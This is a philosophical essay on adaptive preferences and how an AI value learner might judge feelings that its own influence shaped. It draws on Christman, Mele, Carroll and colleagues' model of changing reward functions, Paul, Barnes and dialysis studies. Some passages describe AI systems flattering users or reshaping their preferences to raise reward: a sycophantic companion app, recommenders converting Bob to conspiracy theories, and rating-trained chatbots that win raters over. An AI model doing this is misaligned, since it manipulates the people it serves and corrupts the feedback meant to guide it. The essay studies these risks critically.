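Christman describes alienation as a strong reaction. An alienated person feels constricted by the trait, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Mixed feelings or wry acceptance don't count. Quante objects that Christman switches between alienation and "deep" alienation, and that the test is too weak if only the deep kind matters. This is a difficulty for adapted feelings because few people would be deeply alienated from a month of pleasant evenings, even if they had some doubts about them.

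### The test as a procedure

These conditions suggest a procedure for a value learner. The learner first reconstructs what caused the change in feeling and tells the person. It then asks whether they would have agreed to the process, whether they accept the result now that they know its cause, and whether they would keep the result if they could choose.

People can answer differently when asked whether they would have agreed to a change in their feelings beforehand, whether they accept it now, and whether they want to keep the result. A widower whose grief has faded after some years would have refused, at the funeral, any offer to make him miss his wife less. He now accepts being calmer, but he would like some of the grief back, at least on her birthday. An amateur violinist is pleased with her playing because her teacher, afraid of losing the fees, has praised everything she does. She would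 never have agreed to this, and she no longer accepts her contentment as a fair verdict on her playing, but she might still want to keep the feeling because it lets her perform without shaking. Similarly, a man whose father punished him for every late arrival may be glad that he is punctual but hate how he became so.

In Mele's case, the last in the table, an addiction specialist named Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study it. She then finds that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and can't get rid of the craving.

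| | Would have agreed to the process? | Accepts the result? | Would keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widower's faded grief | No | Yes | Not entirely |
| Violinist's contentment | No | No | Yes |
| Punctual son | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's craving | Yes | No | No |

Under Christman's 1991 conditions, agreement to the process is decisive, so Alice's craving would pass and the son's punctuality would fail. Under his later conditions, the craving would fail and the punctuality would pass. Mele responded to Alice's case by adding a condition about the present. Weimer (2009) reports in *Beyond History* that Mele proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it.

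The best guide for a value learner seems to be whether the person accepts the result. Requiring agreement to the process rules out too much, because no child agrees to an upbringing. It also leaves open when the person should have agreed, since the widower would have answered differently at the funeral than he would today. Asking whether someone would keep a feeling confuses what the feeling is evidence of with how pleasant it is to have. The violinist's contentment may be worth keeping even though it is no evidence that she plays well.

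### What Mara would have to hear

The verdict on Mara depends on what the reconstruction shows. If quick, attentive replies raised her adaptation level, Colburn's condition gives no reason to discount the 7, and she can say whether she minds. If her friends became hard to reach and she then decided that they were dull company, the influence was covert, and her low rating of them should not count. If she has only become a stricter rater, the test can't correct this scale recalibration, because no feeling has changed and she has nothing to accept or reject.

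In a worse case, the logs show that the company trained the AI to agree with its users because agreement keeps them talking, and that for a month it has taken Mara's side in every disagreement with her friends. When she hears this, she says she would never have agreed to it. She still accepts her enjoyment of the evenings, because talking things through has helped her sleep, but she is dismayed at how impatient she has become with her friends.

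Based on her answers, her rating of 7 for the AI passes the test, but her rating of 4 for her friends fails. Christman's version allows this, since it asks people to reflect on themselves piece by piece. But the system now has no rating of her friends to compare with her rating of the AI, because the test can disqualify a feeling without showing what she would have felt otherwise.

It is also unclear who should tell the feeling's owner how it was formed. The company has the best records of what happened, but it has an interest in describing the month as "attentive listening".

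### Preference-change preferences in AI research

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, brought this concern into AI research as "preference-change preferences". The paper adds to the earlier emphasis on meta-preferences by Armstrong, one of its four authors. The four argue that how a preference was formed still matters even if it satisfies the person's meta-preferences. They wanted a new field, "preference science", to study how AI systems change what people want and to separate permissible change from manipulation.

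Their causal framework is relevant to the reconstruction step. In it, a person's behaviour, capabilities and choice architecture (the environment in which they choose) shape their preferences, which in turn shape their behaviour. A recommender system that gets someone to click on a certain kind of video may make them like such videos, then treat that preference as if it had already existed. Mara's month on the app could work the same way, with each evening making the next more appealing.

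The paper bases its ethics of preference change partly on Colburn. It treats manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable, and learning and character planning as acceptable. But it describes the unacceptable cases as ones where the user was unaware of the process, which is broader than Colburn's condition. Under this broader condition, ordinary hedonic adaptation would also be suspect if Mara failed to notice it.

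The remaining guidance comes from behavioural science and law, including Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and a draft European ban on AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort behaviour harmfully. Franklin and colleagues conclude that there is strong reason to prefer mechanisms that aren't manipulative, have the person's interests in mind and help with the person's own goals. This is sensible, but it describes what people have reason to want without showing what they do want, and someone might be happy for an app to trick her into liking vegetables.

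Later proposals use related questions. *Constructive Alignment* proposes asking people about the result of a change rather than the process. In the moral graph, a method for collecting values from the public, people judge whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser.

### Do origins settle anything?

A natural objection is that a bad origin doesn't make a preference bad. *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) argues that Colburn never shows anything wrong with preferences that hidden influences produce. Colburn had already admitted that his account won't persuade people who don't care about autonomy, though he thinks they must then explain why adaptive preferences seem troubling.

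A value learner can give a better answer because it uses feelings as evidence. The reading of a thermometer held over a kettle may happen to match the temperature of the room, but it is no reason to think so. Similarly, if the AI's constant agreement would have pleased Mara whatever its company was like, her pleasure is little evidence about that company. The origin of her pleasure removes one reason for thinking that she values the company, but other reasons can replace it, and the origin doesn't prove that she would be wrong to value it. The punctual son has seen for years what his punctuality is good for, and that supports his valuing it however he acquired it.

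This defence is narrower than the original view. It discounts a feeling because its cause was not sensitive to what the person values. Her acceptance of the cause is only a rough sign of whether it was, since people can accept processes that mislead them and resent ones that taught them something.

### Engineered values

Mele's best-known cases are about "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the usual way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Most people feel that only the first is autonomous, but nothing in their present minds could explain the difference. Frankfurt appears to deny that there is any difference to explain, at least for free action and responsibility.

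Weimer thinks the twins are also a problem for Christman's later test, because a person's present psychology determines how she would respond to learning her history. That doesn't seem to follow, since the twins would learn different histories and could react differently. But a careful brainwasher would also implant indifference to where one's values came from, and then both twins would pass.

Mele's mature account depends directly on how an attitude was formed. A person is compelled to have an attitude, in Mele's special sense, if it arose by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. She is not compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself. She is also not compelled if she has or once had other attitudes that would support identifying with this one, unless those are also unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't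 ask for.

By this standard Mara's contentment is probably not compelled. She chose to open the app each night, and a few good evenings with her friends might undo the change. But Weimer points out that being able to get rid of a desire is not enough. His example is Beth, another experimental addict, who has the willpower to quit if she judged it best, but whose addiction stops her from thinking about it properly. He would also require that she be able and disposed to reconsider when the evidence warrants it. By that test, it would matter whether Mara would notice if her friends stopped calling.

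If the engineering leaves the implanted twin with no trace of her old values, it becomes unclear whom the correction is for. A system that discounts her present feelings is then serving the woman she used to be. That may be right, but her acceptance can't justify it, because she accepts what she has become.

### Not knowing where a feeling came from

The procedure requires a true account of what caused the feeling, and people are bad at giving one. Christman himself reviews evidence that people tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, misidentify their own motives, and find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. In experiments on "choice blindness", people have given reasons for choices they never made. Mara would rather think that the app understood her, so she has a motive to reject the finding that it flattered her.

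Telling people how a feeling was formed can itself do harm. Christman imagines someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to the relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to redouble that commitment. Christman thinks something similar can happen within a single mind. If Mara enjoys the evenings less after studying the logs, the cause may be what she learned or simply the act of studying them.

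Christman replies that his test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. He thinks people have authority to speak for their own values because they are the ones who must adopt them, not because they are experts on themselves. That is a reasonable basis for political legitimacy, which was his subject. Armstrong could perhaps borrow the argument, since he thinks he is defining people's values rather than discovering them. But the argument doesn't help a system that treats Mara's answers as evidence of something she could be wrong about.

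A review of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to the hypothetical form of the test. If it is enough that someone *would* not feel alienated, the review argues, then a person who has never examined her life can count as fully autonomous, and other people can make the judgment for her. An AI system that predicted Mara's answers to save her the trouble would be making that judgment for her.

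### When the process shapes the judge

The influence that produced a feeling may also have produced the person's willingness to accept it. Friedman's obedient wife might learn exactly how her upbringing made her obedient and still approve of every step. Christman recognised this problem in 1991, when he objected to a similar theory that strong enough conditioning could persist even after the person learned about it.

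He replies that self-appraisal doesn't count if distorting factors guarantee its result. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. He intends this condition to prevent a regress. Because it excludes certain influences outright, the person doesn't need to reflect again to approve of her reflection.

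The reply works for the wife if her education really did leave her unable to question obedience, and for the twin whose brainwashers fixed her answer in advance. But someone else has to decide that a person's reflection is defective, since she can't see the defect herself. Christman's examples are also extreme, and he concedes that the condition needs refining because everyone reflects in systematically distorted ways. A month of agreeable conversation may make Mara only a little more tolerant of flattery, without guaranteeing any answer. If she then forgives the app for flattering her, her forgiveness passes the test.

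## The view that an unadapted standpoint should decide

If a month of flattery has made Mara more forgiving of flattery, asking her whether she forgives it doesn't help much, but someone the flattery hasn't affected might be able to help. People do something similar when they take a friend to see a house they have already fallen in love with.

The obvious person to ask is Mara as she was a month ago. She had real opinions, some of which she may have written down, and the app had no chance to shape them. People sometimes give an earlier self this authority on purpose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman with health problems who expects to ask her AI assistant for unhealthy food and tells it to refuse any such request. Later, she asks it to help her order some.

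But Mara may also have changed for good reasons. Perhaps she learned something about her friends that had nothing to do with the app. She would have learned it even if she had never opened the app. The judgment she would make today in that case reflects the month's other influences but not the app's.

An outsider has not spent evenings with the AI and so has no reason to defend them. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Real outsiders fall short of this ideal, but health economists still use them when they ask the public, rather than patients, to rate an illness.

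In his 1979 book, Brandt makes the ideal judge a version of the person. According to the summary in the blogger Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a life is judged by how far it satisfies the desires the person would have with full information. Peter Railton's version, quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. A fully informed Mara would know both what the app is like and what she is missing. Her answer would be a meta-preference that the real Mara may not have yet.

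### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues built a model in which these standpoints correspond to different formulas. An AI system acts in steps and collects a reward at each one. Most such models have a single reward function, but this one has a reward function for each of the person's possible "cognitive states", written $\theta$. A cognitive state covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in state $\theta_t$, and the system takes an action $a_t$ that can change both. The probability of each result is

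$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores every step from the point of view of $\theta$, including steps where the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to what a system would do after they had changed, even though they would welcome it by then.

One available policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, is for the system always to do nothing. The person may still change under this policy, and the course their states would take is the baseline. By the paper's definition, a policy influences someone if it shifts the probabilities of the courses their states could take away from that baseline, whether or not anyone intended it.

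It remains to choose whose scores count at each step. The paper compares eight choices. Below, $r_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system maximises, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be at each step if the system did nothing | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ |
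| Privileged reward | One state $\theta^*$ that the designer chooses | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ |
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ |
| Final reward | The person at the end, after $H$ steps | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that keep to the baseline |
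| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | A comparison with inaction instead of a total |

Under initial reward, the earlier self decides, and under natural shifts reward, the self who would have existed without the influence decides. An outsider or a fully informed self could decide only as the privileged state $\theta^*$. Real-time reward uses whatever the person feels at the time, and final reward uses whatever they feel at the end.

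Existing systems already resemble some of these. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is more like final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. If flattery wins over the rater, the training rewards it.

### Five steps with Bob

Suppose a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob in his natural state scores every step with them at −100 and every step without them at +10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores steps with them at +100 and steps without them at −100. One step without them turns him back. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system runs for five steps.

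| Who judges | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | 5 × −100 = −500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Final Bob | 5 × 100 = 500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |

If the system does nothing, Bob never changes, so every judge gives 50. A system that maximised real-time or final reward would convert him. A system that maximised initial reward would leave him alone. So would one that maximised natural shifts reward, because Bob would have stayed as he was without the system's influence.

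Making the system plan less far ahead helps only sometimes. Over two steps, converting Bob has a real-time total of 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him becomes worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible states and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will influence the person once it plans far enough ahead. But even a system that plans one step ahead may use clickbait, which brings immediate reward and reduces trust later. Under final reward, the converted Bob does the scoring, so converting him is worthwhile even over one step.

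Bob ends up happy and only the first step bothered him, but another example in the paper makes it hard to accept 300 as the right answer on those grounds. In one state, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence moves them to a second state, in which they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. In both states they would rather the system did nothing, yet five steps of influence have a real-time total of 80, against 25 for inaction. The total is higher only because the person gives higher numbers in the second state, and adding these to the first state's numbers assumes that both are on the same scale.

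So there is a case for letting the unadapted Bob decide. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to work out, she becomes energetic and wants the nudges, including future ones that she will resent when she is tired. Her payoffs are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the unadapted Bob and the energetic Diana, but no formula based only on payoffs can support both judgments.

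Tired Diana is as untouched by exercise as natural Bob is by conspiracy theories, so being untouched can't be the whole reason to trust him. The difference seems to be that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, which lead him to value more of them, while exercise doesn't deceive Diana about exercise. A system that had to choose between the selves would therefore need to know something about the history of the change, which is what the endorsed-change test was meant to check.

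### Loyalty to an earlier self

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out natural. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that maximised his initial reward would show him conspiracy theories forever, and would convert him again if he lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

It could happen wherever a system learns someone's preferences once and then optimises for them. Their example is Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when his therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot might keep encouraging these thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A single early measurement also may not capture a settled view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises the assumption that people's moral preferences are a stable target, and points out that repeated measurements can reveal whether and how they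 change. Learning Charlie's preferences again later may not solve the problem, because by then he may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

In the paper's cooking game, lock-in can look like ordinary clumsiness. A player starts out caring about delivering finished dishes and not at all about putting onions in the pots. Players come to like what they do, so each onion they add moves their preferences halfway toward caring only about adding onions. A robot partner that served the player's initial preferences would have a reason to stand in front of the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score.

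Natural shifts reward avoids this kind of lock-in. The Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist would, if left alone, be one for the first step and natural for the other four. Those selves would score constant exposure to conspiracy theories at 100 − 400 = −300, and one last conspiracy theory followed by nothing at 100 + 40 = 140, so the system would choose the second. But it wouldn't help anyone become better than they would have been without it, which people want a tutor or a therapist to do.

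Neither objective protects Derek, whose case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would come to hate the life and would score each step of it at −10. A system that maximised initial reward would make him a poet and keep him one. So would one that maximised natural shifts reward, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. Final reward has a stranger best policy, which is to push him until the last step and then stop, apparently so that he has regained his ambition by the time he judges the outcome.

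Derek said he wanted to write poetry even at the expense of his happiness, but he no longer wants to, and he is miserable. The assistant is making him unhappy for the sake of an earlier self who is no longer there to enjoy the result. Carroll and colleagues note that the later self in such examples can be arbitrarily unhappy. The natural Bob seemed a good judge because the influence would have misled him, but nothing has misled Derek, who has found out how he feels about life as a poet.

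The strongest claims for an earlier self come from people who regard the change as a kind of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His request may explain why she should honour his wishes, but it also weakens their authority over his later life. If the rich landowner is someone else, the young man has no more right to run his life than any other stranger. The encyclopedia raises the same problem about people with dementia whose current preferences conflict with their earlier ones. If the illness has made someone a different person, holding them to their old preferences is like holding them to another person's.

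### At least as good as doing nothing

If every self has some claim, a cautious system could act only when none of them would object. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every state that the person could reach prefers it, or is indifferent, to inaction. Writing $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total that $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, the condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

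Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. ParetoUD, the last objective in the table above, also requires the system to do better where possible, by choosing a passing policy that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another.

The rule compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores, so it doesn't need a common scale. It also extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, wanted nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could meet this standard by changing how people judge, so he proposed that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

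The rule gives every self a veto. For the natural Bob, each step of conspiracy theories is 110 points worse than a step of nothing, so any policy that includes one fails. Only inaction is left, even though the converted Bob would score five steps of it at −500. Diana's trainer must also do nothing, because tired Diana objects. This will happen whenever at least one reachable self considers inaction strictly better than every other policy, and the more ways a system could change someone, the more selves could object.

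The rule does sometimes permit action. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

*Constructive Alignment* concludes that this kind of robustness "collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers add some account of how to evaluate preference change. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, but suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps reconsider building it. That seems right for a machine that spreads conspiracy theories but is less convincing for a personal trainer, since people pay trainers to push them to exercise when they would rather not.

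It can also be unclear what counts as inaction. Researchers who study how social media changes people have compared recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. Someone could be better off with an algorithm than with random posts, but worse off than with no platform. Who that person would have been without the influence also depends on which alternative counts as its absence.

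### Can anyone be fully informed?

A fully informed self would avoid some of these problems, because she would know that conspiracy theories are false and that Derek will hate writing poetry. In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two objections that Connie Rosati raised to letting this self decide.

The first problem is that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. To understand every option, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. Imagine someone with little empathy who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel the friends' discomfort to know about it, and so may want her to be kinder. But she may not care about this, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't care what an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants.

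Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Suppose the adviser has to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character, and each life would destroy the character needed to appreciate the other. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so readily that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

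*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs David Sobel's 1994 argument about how the adviser gets her information. She may be unable to judge some lives without living them. If she lives several in a row, she brings memories to the later ones that the person would not have had, so she experiences them differently. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she reaches each verdict knowing different things, and something has to combine the verdicts.

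Most replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Norlin says that Rosati doesn't show the adviser to be impossible, and that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows *everything* about a person's options, so they don't count against the view that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* questions Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never be wrong, since no moral theory could meet that standard. It also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell in which the adviser compares lives in pairs and aims for accuracy without perfect precision. A commenter adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the lives may be incomparable.

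Rosati makes a related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include her personal ideals. On this view, a tactless person who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to her empathetic adviser.

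These replies work better for a theory of the good than for correcting adaptation. If Mara's adviser knows only what Mara can now take in, she may be better informed but still share Mara's raised adaptation level and find an ordinary evening with friends dull. If she can instead appreciate those evenings as Mara used to and the AI's company as Mara does now, it isn't clear whose taste she would use to choose between them, so Rosati's question returns.

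David Enoch (2005) asks why anyone should idealise the judge. People replace a watch's battery because the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *determined* the time, a weak battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why her informed desires should count for more than her actual ones. This is a serious objection to Brandt and Railton, and perhaps to Armstrong, since he regards his method as defining a person's values. The objection doesn't affect a value learner that uses feelings as evidence, since information can make feelings better evidence.

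### Choosing before you know

The earlier self has a different problem with information. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences also change their deepest preferences. She calls such experiences transformative, and her main example is having a first child. People usually try to decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent and asking how good it would be for them, but someone who can't know what parenthood is like can't value it this way. It is also unclear whether the values that matter are the ones the person has now or the ones they will have as a parent.

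If Paul is right, a judge can be unadapted because she doesn't know what the experience is like. A month ago, Mara had never had an AI companion, so her low opinion of the idea was at best a guess. Outsiders may be even worse placed to judge. The encyclopedia's clearest cases involve the senses. Someone who has always been able to hear can't appreciate what it is like to be deaf, or the reverse.

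Many philosophers think people can know more than this. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into. Nobody can describe the experience, but it still seems rational to look. Paul replies to Harman that anyone with such similar experience may already have been transformed. She replies to the others that relying on reports or averages is different from choosing authentically, because an authentic choice requires people to assign a value to the experience themselves. Sarah Moss also doubts the averages, because people often can't rule out belonging to a group for whom the averages are wrong.

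A value learner can set authenticity aside because it is estimating what Mara values, not making a life choice for her. It could use reports from other people who have tried such apps, but those people have adapted, so relying on them means giving up the unadapted standpoint.

Pettigrew instead proposes that a person should maximise a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose that a month ago Mara rated evenings with her friends 8 and guessed that she would give an AI companion 2. Now she gives her friends 4 and the AI 7. If her earlier self gets weight $w$ and her present self gets the rest, her friends score $8w + 4(1-w)$ and the AI scores $2w + 7(1-w)$. Her friends score higher if $w$ is more than one third.

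Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance, when the problem was how to regard them as herself. It also assumes that an 8 from last month and a 7 from this month are on the same scale. Pettigrew offers a way of matching scales, but if Mara has become a stricter rater, the system would first have to detect that. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, her plans can become inconsistent.

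Agnes Callard suggests that people often approach a new life gradually, guided by provisional reasons. Someone who wants to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what she is trying to taste, but she has a rough idea that there is something worth learning. The earlier self can therefore have a say in the change without knowing how it will turn out. A system could ask what Mara hoped for when she downloaded the app. If she wanted to practice talking about her feelings so that she could be closer to her friends, her present contentment is not what she was aiming for.

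### Which Mara?

On the figures above, Mara's earlier self prefers her friends to the AI by 8 to 2. The 8 deserves more trust than the 2, which was a guess, because she had spent many evenings with her friends and none with an AI. A system could discard the 2 and use the 8 to replace her present rating of her friends, which the endorsed-change test disqualified. Her friends would then lead by 8 to 7, though the lead is slight and the two ratings come from different months.

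Without the app, Mara would probably also choose her friends, but how strongly depends on why she cooled towards them. If the app caused it, she would still rate them about 8. This standpoint removes only the app's influence, so if they had become hard to reach for another reason, such as a new baby, she might still cope as the fox did, by deciding they were dull, and rate them 4.

The outsider's verdict depends on who the outsider is. One of the neglected friends would want Mara back, and so has a stake in the verdict. Somebody who has never used a companion app would probably side with the friends, but knows as little about it as Mara did a month ago. A contented user would side with the AI, but has adapted just as Mara has.

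A fully informed Mara might choose either, or want some evenings of each. Nobody can consult her, so the system would have to predict her answer, and its designers' opinions about chatbots could easily influence the prediction. If being fully informed only meant knowing facts the real Mara could learn, such as how often the app flattered her and how often her friends called, it would be simpler to tell the real Mara those facts and ask her.

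Scoring by Mara's present or final feelings favours the AI by 7 to 4. If the earlier Mara would rather have had no app than lose her evenings with friends, the nightly talks would probably be forbidden by the rule that every self must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing. The rule might allow an app that talked to her only when none of her friends were free, since both the earlier and the present Mara could prefer that to having no app. But if she could also become someone who finds talking to machines degrading, that Mara would object, and the app would have to stay silent.

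## The view that adapted people judge their own lives best

All three corrections let someone or something overrule how Mara feels now. Their opponents think her feelings need no special correction, because she knows what these evenings are like and most of the people who would correct her don't. People who have lived for years with an illness, a disability or an unusual way of life often say that outsiders misunderstand it. On this view, outsiders should usually believe them.

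Adaptation can also be an achievement. A man who loses his sight may learn to read braille, cook by touch and find his way around a new city. If he is content five years later, that is partly because of what he can now do. A system that discounted all contentment that follows a loss would treat him like the fox in the fable, who changed his opinion of the grapes without learning anything about them.

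It would also mean that nothing he said could count in favour of his own life. If he complained, the system would take his complaint as evidence that blindness is bad, and if he said his life was good, it would discount the answer because people get used to blindness. Philosophers call it an epistemic injustice when prejudice against a group leads people to give its members' word too little weight, and a learning system could do this to millions of people at once.

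### Barnes on disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), describes disability as "in no way a sub-optimal feature". She allows that it can be a harm in a restricted sense. A deaf person, for example, misses some things that hearing people enjoy, but it doesn't follow that her life is worse on the whole. Barnes later called this the "mere-difference" view.

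Critics may object that disabled people say they are content only because they have adapted to having fewer options. Barnes replies that critics must first show independently that disability is worse. As the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen understand the term, a preference is adaptive only if limited options led someone to prefer something worse, so calling disabled people's preferences adaptive assumes what critics need to show. On Elster's account, an adaptive preference doesn't have to be for something worse, but Barnes thinks too many preferences would then count as adaptive, since few people form any of their preferences as rationally as the account requires. Bovens's test of coherence doesn't help the critics either, because many disabled people's preferences are coherent.

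Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that the mere-difference view fails to explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they have misunderstood the view and neglected what is unusual about the evidence in debates over disability. Most people who judge disabled lives have never lived one, which is surely part of what is unusual. Causing someone a disability without asking them can be wrong even if their new life is no worse, because it changes their life drastically.

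### Is adaptation the problem?

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are defective, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are defective. Suppose two sisters are content to stay in their home town, one because she could never afford to leave and the other after turning down jobs elsewhere. If staying wastes one sister's talents, it wastes the other's too. Otherwise, the first sister's lack of money is regrettable, but it doesn't make her contentment a mistake. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends the older idea that the adaptation itself can be irrational.

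Dorsey is discussing which preferences should matter for morality, justice and a person's own good. The origins of contentment still matter when a system uses it as evidence, because the first sister might have become content anywhere she had to live.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Ordinary preferences also depend on people's past choices, so he presumes that adaptive ones are acceptable unless something shows otherwise. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, even if she has never reflected on it. So one of the main defences of adapted preferences relies on an endorsement test. If Mara would reject her contentment on reflection, Bruckner has no reason to defend the 7.

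Bruckner admits that the test needs more work. Some people would endorse circular preferences, so not just any reflection can count, but requiring full information would bring back the problems with ideal advisers. He also doesn't think that second-order preferences automatically outrank first-order ones. Like Watson, he distinguishes a wish about one's wants from a considered judgment about them. A critic might still say that a talented person who keeps her ambitions low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life, however sincerely she endorses them. Bruckner rejects this, but people who find it obvious will want a standard that doesn't depend on her approval.

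### Who makes the error?

Health researchers can test whether outsiders or adapted people are mistaken, because both can rate the same condition. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. People with many other serious conditions also rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, a pattern researchers call the disability paradox.

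Perhaps patients have adapted in ways healthy people fail to foresee. But patients might also feel worse than healthy people and give the same feeling a higher rating, or people in either group might misremember how they felt.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to separate these explanations. They compared 49 patients who had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. A dialysis machine filters the patient's blood, usually three times a week for about three hours each time, and patients must also keep to a strict diet.

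For a week, participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. They rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so memory could do little to distort their answers. At the end of the week, they also estimated their average mood in other circumstances.

| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
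|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood recalled for the same week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The patients' measured mood was only 0.13 below the healthy group's, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23. Yet the healthy people expected their average mood on dialysis to be negative, which was far below the patients' measured mood (by 1.7 standard deviations).

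The patients also greatly overestimated how much their illness had lowered their mood, though by less than the healthy people did. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but people without kidney disease averaged 0.83. Healthy people's estimates implied that dialysis would lower their mood by 1.05 points, while patients' estimates implied that it had lowered theirs by 0.55. Mara could be just as wrong about how she would feel now if she had never opened the app.

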